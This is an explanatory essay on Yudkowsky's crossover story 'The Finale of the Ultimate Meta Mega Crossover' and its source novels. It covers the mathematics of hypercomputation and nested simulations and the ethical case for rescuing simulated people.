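# Yudkowsky's "The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover": Infinite Computation and the Rescue of Simulated People

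## The story and the two novels it combines

"The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover" is a short story published on 20 September 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial-intelligence theorist. It is crossover fan fiction, meaning a fan's story that combines characters or settings from separate works. It draws on two science-fiction novels, Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994). The story deals with unlimited computing power, simulations inside other simulations, and what the people who run a simulation owe to the people living in it.

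Yudkowsky posted the story on FanFiction.net, a public archive of stories by fans, and announced it in a link post on LessWrong, the group blog about human reasoning that he had founded earlier that year. His pen name on the archive was also "Less Wrong", according to Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an entry on a much longer serial he began in 2010. He told LessWrong readers that "The Finale" was his first fan fiction, and conceded that many people consider crossovers one of the lower forms of writing. In the list of fiction on his own site, he says he intended "a bit of utterly deranged fun" and ended up with "a deep philosophical exploration". He also labels it "crackfic", fan slang for a story with a deliberately absurd premise.

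### Hosts, guests and the base level

A simulation is a program whose successive states represent the successive states of something else, such as a storm, a brain, or, in fiction, a whole inhabited world. The world that runs the program is the host, and the simulated world is the guest. If people in a guest world build computers, they can run a further simulation, which makes their world a host too, so worlds can be nested to any depth. A world that no other world simulates is the base level.

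The host can stop the guest program, save a copy, change a detail and start it again. Time in the guest world depends only on the order of its states, so a host computer may take a year to compute one simulated second, or stand idle for a century between two of them. Nobody inside will notice, because nothing in the simulated state records the delay. For the same reason, the inhabitants have no simple way to find out how many hosts lie above them, or whether there are any.

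### *A Fire Upon the Deep*

Vinge divides the Milky Way into Zones of Thought, roughly concentric regions in which the laws of physics limit how far minds and machines can develop. The Unthinking Depths surround the galactic core, and even human intelligence fails there. Earth is in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine becomes truly intelligent. The Beyond is farther out. Ships there can travel faster than light, and automation becomes more intelligent with distance from the core. The outermost region is the Transcend, home to the Powers, whose minds are so far above the human level that the peoples of the Beyond treat them somewhat like gods.

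Human researchers at the edge of the Transcend open an archive billions of years old and wake the Blight, a malevolent Power that takes over civilisations and controls the bodies of their inhabitants. One ship escapes, carrying children in cold sleep and the Countermeasure, a device that came from the same archive and can stop the Blight. The ship lands on a planet near the bottom of the Beyond. The natives, the Tines, are doglike animals that live in small packs, and each pack has a single mind.

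The rescue party includes Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian at an interstellar communications hub, and Pham Nuwen, a spacefarer from the Slow Zone. A Power called Old One rebuilt Pham from human remains and employs him as its agent. For much of the novel, Pham cannot tell whether his memories come from a real life or Old One made them up. The Blight kills Old One, but Old One first lodges part of itself in Pham's mind. Ravna and Pham reach the Tines ahead of the Blight's fleet, and Pham sets off the Countermeasure.

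It pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light-years. The Blight cannot survive under Slow Zone physics. Neither can the many civilisations in the region it now covers that had no part in the war but depended on machines that no longer work. Pham dies soon after learning that his memories are genuine. Ravna survives, stranded with the children.

The novel's galaxy is divided into Zones that permit different amounts of intelligence, and an ancient device can reset their boundaries. Nobody in the novel runs the galaxy as a program, but a reader who already suspects that worlds have hosts could easily take the Zones for somebody's settings. Egan's novel fully explains what such hosts and settings could be.

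### *Permutation City*

Egan based *Permutation City* partly on his 1992 short story "Dust". The novel opens in the mid-twenty-first century, when doctors can scan a human brain in enough detail for a computer to run it. Egan calls the running program a Copy. It has the memories and character of the person scanned and lives in simulated surroundings, at best about seventeen times slower than people outside. Rich Copies pay for their own hardware, but all Copies depend on computers in the outside world and on laws that other people can change.

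A Copy's surroundings are less complete than they look. In Egan's *Permutation City*, when a Copy named Paul glances around his room, the program traces imaginary light rays backwards from the cells of his simulated retinas to find out which parts of the room it has to compute. It computes the middle of his field of vision in great detail and the edges in far less. Paul sees a convincing room wherever he turns because the program fills it in as he turns.

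The Autoverse, by contrast, is an artificial universe with what EBSCO's *Permutation City by Greg Egan* describes as simplified laws of nature, which the computer applies everywhere, whether or not anyone is watching. It is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each in one of a fixed number of states, which all update together at each step under one rule that depends only on a cell's near neighbours. Simple "atoms" emerge from the rule, and hobbyists build molecules and bacteria from them. One hobbyist, a programmer short of money named Maria Deluca, gets an Autoverse bacterium to evolve, which nobody had managed before. Paul Durham then hires her to design the starting conditions for an Autoverse planet on which life might develop.

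Durham wants the planet for a world of his own. He has designed another cellular automaton, called the TVC universe, whose cells act as computers that build more computers around their edge, so that its memory and processing power grow forever but are finite at every step. Its residents call their society Elysium. Durham sells places there to wealthy Copies who fear for their safety on ordinary hardware, and he persuades Maria to let him include a Copy of her. He runs the first moments of the TVC universe on rented computers and then turns it off, expecting it to continue without any computer.

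Maria's Copy wakes after some seven thousand years of Elysian time to learn that her planet in the Autoverse has produced intelligent life, the Lambertians, insect-like creatures that think in swarms. Because Elysium hosts the Autoverse, the Elysians have always assumed that they control it. By the time Maria wakes, though, they can no longer pause or alter the program, and Durham hopes to regain that power by convincing the Lambertians that they have makers. When visitors from Elysium suggest that someone made their world, the Lambertians reject the idea, because they are finding a set of equations that accounts for the Autoverse with no maker and no starting point. The rules of the TVC universe, which runs the Autoverse, then begin to break down, because the Autoverse has the simpler and more self-sufficient explanation. The Elysians escape by launching another world and leave the old one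 to the Lambertians.

### The Dust Theory and Egan's objection to it

Durham's confidence at the launch comes from the Dust Theory, the idea that a mind exists wherever its pattern can be found, even if no computer runs it. He arrives at it through experiments on a Copy of himself. The computer first runs the Copy normally, and in later runs it spaces the Copy's states out in time, spreads the work over distant processors, and computes the states out of order. The Copy never notices a difference. Durham concludes that a stream of experience needs only the right set of states, however they are arranged in space and time. If so, the computer may be unnecessary too. Some of the universe's unconnected events, the "dust", would represent the Copy's next state if anyone picked them out, and others would represent the state after that, so the Copy continues to exist in the dust.

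In *The Dust Theory*, a page of questions and answers he put online in 2007, Egan concedes that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state follows from its initial state however the computer does the calculation, so the Copy was bound to report that everything had gone normally. One of the runs is also almost certainly impossible as the novel tells it. Durham's computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then fills in the interval backwards, but no known method would find the later state of a simulated brain without working through thousands of states in between. (A reader sent Egan an algorithm, Hashlife, that skips steps in some cellular automata, but Egan doubts it would help with anything like a human body.) His repair is to have the computer work through the ten seconds in a scrambled encoding, decode the last state, and then produce the ordinary, readable states in whatever order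 Durham likes. This makes the scene possible but much less persuasive. Anyone who thinks scrambled states can carry experience will say the Copy has already lived through the ten seconds before the demonstration begins, and that belief already assumes much of the theory.

The weakest step is the last one, from the scattered computer to the dust. In every one of Durham's runs, a machine produces each state from others by a rule, and a different starting state would have led to different results. Random events are not connected in this way. Somebody has to select them, and any pattern comes entirely from that selection. Readers have put a version of this objection to Egan, arguing that states must cause one another to form a conscious mind. He replies that, under the theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. That reply is consistent, but it will persuade only someone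 who already holds that view of causality, and Egan himself claims only that he has not yet heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds.

Egan's own reason for doubting the "pure" Dust Theory is empirical: he finds the universe "far too orderly" for it. The theory implies that every arrangement of dust containing an observer is real. An observer needs enough order for memories and a lasting sense of self, but does not need the same simple laws to hold in every distant galaxy. Suppose an observer's surroundings include thirty yes-or-no details that don't affect the observer's survival. There are more than a billion (2³⁰) ways to fill them in, and perhaps one of those fits a uniform physical law. Real surroundings contain vastly more than thirty such details. So if all the arrangements exist, nearly all observers should find themselves amid chaotic events, but we do not.

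The argument is good but has a gap. It assumes that every arrangement counts equally, and when there are infinitely many arrangements, "most of them" has no meaning without a measure, which is a weighting of how much each one counts. A defender of the theory could choose a measure that favours simple and regular worlds. But then the weighting, rather than the dust, would explain the order we see, which is close to what Egan suspects. He thinks that something else must be going on, but says he has never managed to make the idea precise. He tried to dramatise it in the novel's ending. Under the pure theory, Elysium and the Autoverse would both persist. Their struggle over which is the primary reality is meant to hint at some deeper principle that the Elysians have not understood, though Egan admits that the hint is not very rigorous.

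He added a further correction on 19 December 2009, three months after Yudkowsky's story came out. Durham starts the TVC universe in a "Garden of Eden", a state that its rule could never produce. If *R* is the rule that turns each state into the next, then *G* is a Garden of Eden when no state *F* satisfies *R*(*F*) = *G*. Several times before, Durham had seemed to be a Copy, then woken after the shutdown and found another explanation for his memories. This time he wants proof that he is sane. He reasons that if he can trace his world's history back to a state with no possible predecessor, only that history could account for his experience.

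The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to Egan a problem with Durham's use of a Garden of Eden to guarantee himself a single history. By a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill, any cellular automaton that has a Garden of Eden also has two different states, *H*₁ and *H*₂, with the same successor, so *R*(*H*₁) = *R*(*H*₂). In an extreme case, a rule turns every cell blank, so any state with a mark in it is a Garden of Eden and all states have the same successor. Somebody who lives in a state with two possible predecessors cannot work out which one preceded it. Durham might be lucky and have no such fork in his own past, but any rule that allows a Garden of Eden also allows these forks.

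In the novel, Durham and Maria let intelligent life evolve in an Autoverse, where billions of creatures struggle and die along the way, and hardly anyone objects. This is Egan's greatest regret about the book. He now thinks that anyone who did such a thing would be "utterly morally bankrupt".

### What happens in the crossover

This outline of "The Finale" is partial because it relies on readers' remarks and Yudkowsky's own notices, which reveal very little of the plot. One of the characters is Vinge's Ravna. She never thinks about simulations in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but in Yudkowsky's story she has to consider them and the possibility of breaking out of one into the world that hosts it. She is certain that anyone who keeps escaping in this way will reach a base level after finitely many steps. The story combines this with a premise of unlimited computing power and the moral question of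 whether hosts have a duty to rescue the people in their simulations instead of letting those lives end. The public descriptions do not cover the order of events, the characters' final decision or the ending.

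## What mathematics says about infinite computing power and nested simulations

The unlimited computing power in "The Finale" could mean that a computer has as much time and memory as any task requires but never reaches the end of an endless task, or that it can finish infinitely many steps and then use the result. Only the second kind of computer can answer questions that no ordinary computer could answer even in principle. Mathematicians call this hypercomputation, and the usual example is solving the halting problem, which means deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops.

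### Why no program solves the halting problem

Simply running a program can show that it stops, but not that it runs forever. If it is still going after a million steps, it might stop at the next step or never, and waiting longer doesn't settle the question. A solution would have to give the right answer for every program after a finite wait, and the British mathematician Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. The modern proof is short and relies on the fact that a program is a piece of text, so one program can take another program's text, or its own, as input.

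1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program P and any input, always stops, and correctly prints "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out what P does with its own text as input. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H prints "halts" for this case, D loops forever and H is wrong. If H prints "runs forever", D stops and H is wrong again.

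The argument works against any program proposed as H, so no program can give the right answer for every program. A program can still be right in particular cases. If one program always prints "halts" and another always prints "runs forever", one of them is right about any single question. Ten questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists of answers, and a program that just prints the correct list must exist, even if nobody knows which list that is.

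### Why unlimited time and memory are not enough

The idealised computer in Turing's proof, now called a Turing machine, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. The proof places no limit on the machine's memory or running time, so it already covers computers with unlimited amounts of both.

It also covers the TVC universe, the ever-growing computer world in Egan's novel, because that world is finite at every step. Suppose, to simplify, that it begins as one processor and that the block of processors gains a layer on every side at each step. After *n* steps there are (2*n* + 1)³ processors, which is about eight billion after a thousand steps. One ordinary processor can do the work of all eight billion in turn and then start on the next step. It will be extremely slow, but it will reach every state that the TVC universe ever reaches, so the growth adds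 only speed.

Unlike mortals, immortal residents of such a world could eventually label any program correctly as halting or running forever. They could write "runs forever" beside its name, keep it running, and change the entry to "halts" if it ever stopped. No entry would change more than once. But if a program does run forever, they could never be sure of it.

A host in this position can run any computable guest world for as long as it likes, but has no general way to learn in advance what will happen there. If the host programs the simulation to stop when the last inhabitant dies, the question of whether the inhabitants will die out becomes the question of whether the program halts. The host could work out the answer for some worlds, but no method works for all of them.

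### A computer that finishes infinitely many steps

A hypothetical machine takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, and 1/2ⁿ seconds for its *n*th. Its first *n* steps take 1 − 1/2ⁿ seconds, so it finishes infinitely many steps in one second. If the machine runs an ordinary program, it can be connected to a lamp that starts dark and lights up when the program halts. After one second, the lamp is lit if the program ever halts and dark otherwise.

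This would settle many questions in mathematics. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537 are primes of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1. A program can try larger values of *n* and stop if it finds another such prime, and the lamp will show whether one exists.

The machine must have a rule for what happens after infinitely many steps. The lamp's final state is clear, because it changes at most once. But a lamp that is on for the first half-second, off for the next quarter, on for the next eighth and so on has no natural state at the end of the second. *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (Hamkins and Lewis, 2008) gives a precise rule for such cases. After infinitely many steps, at a point called a limit, the machine returns to the start of its tape. Each cell keeps its value if that value has settled, and becomes 1 if it has kept switching between 0 and 1. The machine then continues computing and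 can pass through further limits.

The rule for unsettled cells lets the machine determine whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The machine searches for these pairs and switches one cell to 1 and back to 0 whenever it finds one. If there are finitely many pairs, the cell settles at 0. If there are infinitely many, it never settles, so the rule sets it to 1 at the limit. An oracle for the ordinary halting problem, meaning an imagined device that correctly answers every question of that kind, could determine whether there is a pair beyond any given number, such as a million. It would have to answer infinitely many such questions to cover every number.

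Hamkins and Lewis leave open whether anyone could build such a machine and ask only what is mathematically possible. They do mention models in general relativity in which one observer runs a computer search forever, while only a finite time passes on a second observer's clock as they wait for a signal that the search has succeeded.

Sam Hughes's short story *I Don't Know, Timmy, Being God Is a Big Responsibility*, from the site Things Of Interest, also depends on the difference between a faster computer and a more powerful one. Outsiders think the story's project is about quantum computing, which the narrator calls a "mind-boggling understatement" because quantum computers already exist and are just faster computers. The narrator is right about the mathematics, since an ordinary computer, given enough time, can work out anything that a quantum computer can. If the computing power in "The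 Finale" is literally infinite, it has to be like the one-second machine, and more speed or memory will not produce it.

### Why there is no strongest computer

Even the one-second machine cannot solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind. It can simulate another such machine through one limit and check whether the other machine has halted by then. But that machine might halt only after its second limit, its tenth, or a limit of limits.

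Hamkins and Lewis prove that no cleverer approach will work, using the same argument that shows H fails. Suppose an infinite time program correctly reports whether any given infinite time program halts. If D is built from it as before, D does the opposite of whatever the program reports about D. The proof works however many steps H takes, as long as D can include H and is one of the programs H is supposed to check. Hamkins and Lewis also show that every infinite time computation either halts or becomes trapped in a permanent loop, but their machines cannot always determine which.

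In 1939 Turing described ordinary machines that could consult an oracle for questions they could not answer themselves. A machine with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem can decide whether any ordinary program halts, but it cannot solve the halting problem for programs that use the oracle. A stronger oracle would solve that problem but create another at the next level, and so on without end. Infinite time machines can reach the lower levels of this hierarchy. With a fixed finite number of limits, they can decide exactly the sets that the language of arithmetic can define with finitely many uses of "for every number" and "there is a number".

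The phrase "infinite computing power" in a story does not specify how powerful the computer is. Characters who can determine the outcome of every ordinary computation might still be living in a simulation run on a stronger computer, which can answer questions they cannot.

### What an ordinary host can fake

Suppose a guest world contains a true halting oracle, and a host with an ordinary computer correctly computes that world's history state by state, never revising a state once computed. Someone in the host world could then have the guests use their oracle to check whether any given program halts, and read the result. The host's ordinary computer would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A host that simulates its guests faithfully must therefore be at least as powerful as any computer they really have. In a nest of faithful simulations, the base level is at least as powerful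 as every world inside it.

Faking an oracle is much easier. If the guests will ask only ten questions and the host happens to have the right answers, it can store them in a table. A host without the answers can rewind the guests' world. When the guests ask about a program, the host saves a copy of their world, answers "runs forever" and lets life go on while it runs the program separately. If the program ever stops, the host returns to the saved copy and answers "halts" instead. Nobody in the restored world remembers the mistake. A corrected answer never needs correcting again, so after finitely many rewinds the first ten answers, or the first million, will all be right, though in general the host can't tell when it has made its last correction. The method works like the immortals' notebook, except that the host revises a whole world instead of a page. It is a grim procedure, because each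 rewind discards a stretch of history with people in it.

Finite testing therefore cannot prove that an oracle is real, because some ordinary program would have given the same answers the guests collect. Many correct answers to hard questions would be good evidence for the much weaker conclusion that somebody outside has far more computing time than the guests do.

An odd result about infinite time machines seems to offer a way around this. Hamkins and Lewis construct an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that such a machine can recognise but cannot write from a blank tape. They compare it to a forgotten melody that a person knows on hearing but cannot sing unprompted. With this sequence, the machine could follow every program that starts from a blank tape until the program either stops or gets stuck in its loop, and so get answers it cannot reach alone. Guests who had an infinite time machine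 and received the sequence from outside could confirm that no machine like theirs had written it from a blank tape. But they would be relying on their own machine, which an ordinary host could have faked, and a fake machine's result would be worthless.

### Whether escapes have to end

A counting argument supports Ravna's belief that escapes from simulations must end at a base level. Let *d* be the number of hosts between a traveller and the base level, including the base level. Each escape into the host running her world lowers *d* by one. A whole number cannot keep falling without reaching zero, so she can make at most *d* escapes.

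The argument assumes that *d* is finite. An endless chain of worlds, each with a host, contains no contradiction, though it is hard to say what would be doing the computing. If every host takes ten of its own steps to compute one step of its guest, then one step in the innermost world takes ten steps one level out and a hundred at the next. In an endless chain, this number grows without limit. Someone might reasonably conclude that a real chain must have a base, but counting steps cannot prove this, because it is a claim about what can exist.

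Ravna's reasoning also assumes that every escape leads to a host that already existed. A LessWrong reader challenged this in a reply to the story, describing how to build a tower of simulations with no last exit. The system creates each outer level only when somebody enters it, so whoever breaks out of one level finds another outside it. The reader agreed that such a tower still has a base level.

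The technique comes from 3-Lisp, a programming language designed by Brian Cantwell Smith. HOPL's *3-LISP*, an entry in an online history of programming languages, dates it to 1982. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Smith (1984) argued that for a program to reason about its own operations, it needs both a way to refer to itself and a theory that makes sense of what it refers to. In 3-Lisp, that theory is an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions, much as a host runs a guest. As Wand and Friedman explain in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, the interpreter for every 3-Lisp program is itself a 3-Lisp program, so it has an interpreter too, and so on up an infinite tower.

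No computer can run infinitely many interpreters directly, and 3-Lisp does not require it. An interpreter that no program has entered just follows the standard rules, so one real processor can follow those rules itself and leave out the rest of the tower. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières and Smith, 1984) addresses how to make such languages run. According to an online article, *3 lisp*, the system creates the next level only when a program calls a "reflective" procedure, which lets the program step out into its own interpreter. The system then builds the state the interpreter would have had if it had been running all along, including the current values of the program's variables and a record of the work still to be done. *An Interpreted Scheme Dialect with a Reflective Tower* (Barnes, 2017) presents a later working system of the same type, in which programs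 can modify the interpreters that run them and new layers appear as programs need them.

The same trick works on a person. Suppose a base-level computer simulates a village, and a woman in it finds a way out.

For her first escape, the base computer creates a laboratory and puts her in it. The laboratory contains a machine with the village on its screen and logs that go back thirty years, although the room is a second old. When she finds a way out of the laboratory, the base computer creates a city with an office where a machine appears to be running the laboratory. Her third escape takes her from the city to a space station, where she finds the city on another screen. She has left three worlds and believes that she is three levels closer to the base, but the base computer has hosted her directly all along, so her *d* is still 1, as it was in the village.

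She could go on like this forever, even though there is only one, fixed base level. An ordinary computer with growing memory, like the one in Egan's *Permutation City*, could keep up the deception without hypercomputation. The memory must grow if she keeps count of her escapes, because a computer with fixed memory has only finitely many states and must eventually repeat one, including her memories. Inventing a city is much harder than restoring the state of an interpreter, but the computer only has to fill in what she examines, as with Paul's room in Egan's novel.

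Now suppose her fourth escape is real and she reaches the base level. At any given moment she has made only finitely many observations, and the base computer could have shown her the same things in a fourth invented world. The LessWrong reader similarly argued that if someone escaped the whole infinite tower, the level outside it might also be newly made. People born at the base level are in no better position than she is. If they search for centuries and find no exit, they have some evidence that there is none, but how much depends on how easily they would expect to find one if they were in a simulation.

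If Ravna had an accurate map of which world runs which, her claim would become an ordinary halting problem. A program could start at her world, move from each world to its host, and stop if it reached a world with no host. A true halting oracle could then tell her whether her escapes would end. But she would have to get both the map and the oracle from the world she was in, and whoever ran that world could have forged them.

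## The moral case for rescuing simulated people

A host that runs a simulated world could copy each of its inhabitants at the moment of death and let them go on living somewhere else. "The Finale" gives its characters unlimited computing power and raises the question of whether a host must do this. The case for such a duty has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Simulated people matter morally as much as other people do.
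2. It is wrong to abandon someone you could save at no cost.
3. Unlimited computing power makes it free to save simulated people.
4. So a host with unlimited computing power should rescue everyone it simulates.

The computing power comes from the story, and the first two premises are a reconstruction of what a reader must add to get from that power to a duty. The second is the easiest to accept. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond does wrong, even if a rescue would muddy their clothes. The premise here is less demanding, since the rescue requires no sacrifice. A host also has less excuse than a passer-by, because it is running the program in which the person drowns.

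### Whether a simulated person counts

A sceptic may think that a simulated brain produces no feelings, just as a simulated storm does not make the computer wet. In that case, a program could describe a drowning in full detail without anybody drowning, and the host could switch it off without wronging anyone.

Yudkowsky took the opposite side in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. This rules out denying someone moral status because they run on silicon, but it helps a simulated person only if that person is conscious.

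The philosopher David Chalmers argues in his book *Reality+* (2022) that simulated people can be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with simulated ones that pass on the same signals, so the person talks and acts as before. It would be strange if replacing one particular neuron ended the person's consciousness. If consciousness instead faded slowly, a person who reasons perfectly well would sincerely report vivid colours while seeing almost none. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely stays.

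A simulated person's reports of being conscious don't prove that they are, because the set-up guarantees those reports, just as it guaranteed what Durham's Copy would report in *Permutation City*. Chalmers relies on the oddness of the alternatives, which someone who believes that experience requires living tissue can accept. But the rescue argument does not depend on certainty that simulated people are conscious. If a rescue involves no sacrifice, even a one-in-a-hundred chance that there is someone to rescue is reason enough to act. Doubt about consciousness justifies refusing only if the rescue would take something from people who certainly are conscious.

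### What unlimited computing pays for

In Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008), a billionaire named Daniel Cliff uses cost as an excuse for erasing simulated creatures. He owns an extraordinarily fast optical processor and uses it to evolve human-level artificial intelligence. His creatures, the crab-like Phites, live in a simulated world called Sapphire. When one group of Phites learns to dissect live rivals and study their anatomy, Daniel keeps that group and the rivals, a few thousand in all, and has his assistant erase the other ten million. He feels no guilt, since the deaths are painless and he doubts that Phites are any more conscious than ordinary crabs. He also considers himself just but not omnipotent, since another processor would cost half a billion dollars and he cannot buy one for every side-branch of evolution.

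Unlimited computing would take this excuse away. Daniel could move the ten million to another processor and still let his chosen few inherit Sapphire. He wouldn't need hypercomputation for this, though it might help the host foresee who will need rescuing. An ordinary computer with endless time and memory can keep any number of people alive by switching between them. In the first round, it computes one step of the first person's life, in the second, one step for each of the first two people, and so on. Person number 1,000 has to wait about half a million steps for her first one, and the gaps between her own steps keep growing, but she can't notice them and her steps never run out.

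Bringing simulated people into the host world creates problems beyond the computing it requires. They need room and legal rights, and billions of arrivals could seriously harm the people who already live there. Moving them to a better simulation avoids these problems, so a duty to rescue them that way is easier to defend.

### Finding the people without running them

A host that wants to rescue everyone has to know which of its programs contain people. Yudkowsky described this difficulty in AI in December 2008. An AI trying to predict human behaviour will look for the most accurate models it can find, and a sufficiently accurate model of a person may itself be a person. The AI might create and discard trillions of these models as it tests its hypotheses, killing somebody each time.

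Yudkowsky's remedy is a test that he calls a nonperson predicate, which examines a program and returns 1 or 0. It must return 1 for every person but may return either for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the program is not a person, but a 1 doesn't show that it is. A test that always returns 1 meets this definition but is useless, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had nothing better. If someone found several good tests, the AI could use them together, because a 0 from any one of them would be enough to show that a program is not a person.

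He had good reason to ask for a one-sided test. A program could run a long calculation and start simulating a person only if the calculation stops, so a test that could always determine whether a program will ever contain a person would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A one-sided test avoids this by returning 1 whenever it can't determine the answer.

One reader suggested checking a saved snapshot of the program for people, since a snapshot isn't conscious until somebody runs it. That would detect a person who is already there, but not reliably those who arise later, as intelligent creatures do in an evolving world like Sapphire.

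Other readers doubted that ending a model is so bad. In *seq rerun nonperson predicates*, a later LessWrong discussion of the idea, one of them argued that a life is worth having once its joy outweighs the sadness of its end. That may justify starting a short life, but it does not justify ending one when nothing would be lost by letting it continue. Another reader made this point by asking whether parents may painlessly kill a child because they brought it into existence.

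A host with infinite computing power might want to search every possible program for people who are suffering. A machine that finishes infinitely many steps in one second could complete the search, but it would have to run each program to determine what happens in it. Finding a famine would require running a program in which people starve, so the search would create the suffering that the host hoped to end. An oracle might answer without running the programs, but the host would have to ask it a precise question. That would require a precise definition of a person, which nobody has.

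The duty in the argument does not require this search, because it concerns people the host is already simulating. A program that never runs contains nobody to save. Anyone who thinks that all possible lives exist anyway, as in the Dust Theory, will disagree, since on that view there are people to rescue in worlds the host cannot reach.

### Ten deaths and ninety survivors

Suppose that computers in ten different worlds are running the same woman's life, and in all ten she is about to drown. A host elsewhere knows her exact state but cannot interfere with any of the ten computers. It makes ninety copies of her at that moment and continues each copy's life on a dry beach. The woman in the water now has a hundred continuations, ninety of which survive. If they all count equally, she should expect a 90 per cent chance of finding herself on a beach. Making 990 copies would raise that chance to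 99 per cent, but ten women would still drown in either case.

A host that controls the ten computers can do much better by stopping each run just before the woman drowns and continuing it on a beach, so that all ten women live. Anyone who accepts that a Copy can survive a pause and a move to another computer should accept that this saves her. Outnumbering the deaths is a method for people the host cannot reach, either because they are in another world or because they died long ago.

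In *Back to the Future*, the life-extension researcher Alexey Turchin proposes using this method to cure past suffering, and also the suffering of people whom a malevolent AI tortures in another universe. A benevolent superintelligence would create 1,000 versions of the victim's next moment in which the pain has stopped or greatly eased. With the next moment of torture included, the victim would have 1,001 possible successors, and could expect relief with a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Any remaining pain would fade over several moments, to keep the chain of memories intact, and the person would then become happier and happier. If the malevolent AI computed another moment of torture, the benevolent one would repeat the procedure.

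The scheme depends on Turchin's view of personal identity, in which a later moment belongs to you if it contains the memory of your present one, whatever produced it. No signal therefore has to travel from the torture chamber to the rescuer's computer. But the rescuer also cannot learn who the victims are, so it must generate all possible minds at random and share the work with similar AIs in other universes. A description only 300 bits long has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A generator that produces every possible mind will also produce minds in agony, unless they are screened out before they run, which would require a test like the one Yudkowsky lacked.

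Turchin also posted the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*. There he described resurrecting every moment of suffering many times. An obvious objection is that somebody would have to live through those moments again. He later added a note pointing to a variant in the comments that creates no new moments of suffering.

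The variant does not answer a more serious objection, which is that the original torture still takes place. Turchin writes of dissolving the suffering moments among a vastly larger number of happy ones. If his assumptions hold, this changes what a victim should expect to feel next, but it does not remove any pain from the world. He estimates that someone unsure about the philosophy would give the method a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working. His alternative is to send tiny robots into the past through a wormhole and upload people when their pain becomes unbearable. The physics is extremely speculative, but such robots could end the original suffering.

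### Whether more copies mean more experience

On 27 September 2009, a week after "The Finale" came out, Yudkowsky published a puzzle about copying people, which he called the anthropic trilemma. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one is a particular observer. In the puzzle, a person who runs as a program buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the person, wakes them for ten seconds and merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, a single person wakes up. The draw is a quantum event, so every ticket wins in some branch of reality if the many-worlds view of physics is right.

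If every copy counts equally, winning has a weight of 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000 and losing has a weight of about 1, so the person should be 99.9 per cent sure of waking up as a winner. Turchin's scheme produces the same odds in the same way. Yudkowsky was reluctant to believe that anyone with a computer could steer their own future like this, but he found the alternatives hard to accept too.

Bostrom suggested to him that the person should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen, when the copies have merged. But anyone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, so by the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of having won at fifteen seconds is 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999, and it cannot fall back to one in a billion. If Bostrom is nevertheless right, a rescuer should never merge the people it has saved. Turchin's procedure merges some of their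 timelines to simplify the computation, so it would lose some of its effect.

A more radical answer is that nobody has a personal future in the sense the puzzle assumes. There are people at each moment, some of whom remember being others, and there is no further fact about which one you will become. On this view, copying cannot move a victim to safety, and the existence of ninety women on beaches does not help the ten in the water.

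Someone could also deny that identical copies add any weight. The ninety women would then count as one if their beaches were identical, but the host could make them count separately by giving each beach a different sunset. Yudkowsky saw a similar loophole in which the lottery player's copies could each see a slightly different scene, forget the difference and then merge.

Yudkowsky observed that quantum branches avoid the puzzle. When a branch splits, even into a trillion, the new branches share its weight, and when they merge, their weights add up to the original amount. He could not see how a similar rule would work for programs, because their owner can add processors.

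According to *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, a later LessWrong post, one writer replied that anticipation is not fundamental and that we should not expect it to work far from everyday life. Another reply drew on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy with the best overall results and never asks which copy it is. The agent still has to decide how much to care about each copy, so the difficulty lies in its values rather than its probabilities. One participant, who had been thinking about copying and probability since 1997, said twelve years after Yudkowsky's post that they knew of no significant progress.

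### Infinitely many runs

With infinitely many runs, the proportion of survivors depends on the order in which the runs are listed. If there are infinitely many drownings and rescues, we could list one drowning, then nine rescues, and keep repeating that pattern. Rescues would make up 90 per cent of the list, however far it goes. We could also list the same events with nine drownings before each rescue. Because neither kind of event ever runs out, this list would still include every drowning and every rescue exactly once, but only 10 per cent of it would be rescues.

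A measure settles the question by giving each event a weight. For instance, the *n*th event on the first list might have a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so that the weights add up to 1. The drownings then have a total weight of 1/2 + 1/2¹¹ + 1/2²¹ + …, or 512/1,023, which is slightly more than half, compared with a tenth when every event counted equally. Any figure for the chance of rescue therefore needs an argument for one measure over the others. Turchin assumes that a superintelligence will find the right one.

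Turchin's reasons for optimism have the same gap. He argues that malevolent AIs must be rare, since most people alive now are not in terrible pain. This argument relies on the idea that we are probably typical observers, which gives anthropic reasoning much of its power (Gunter 2019, *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*). But among infinitely many observers, nobody can tell what is typical without a measure.

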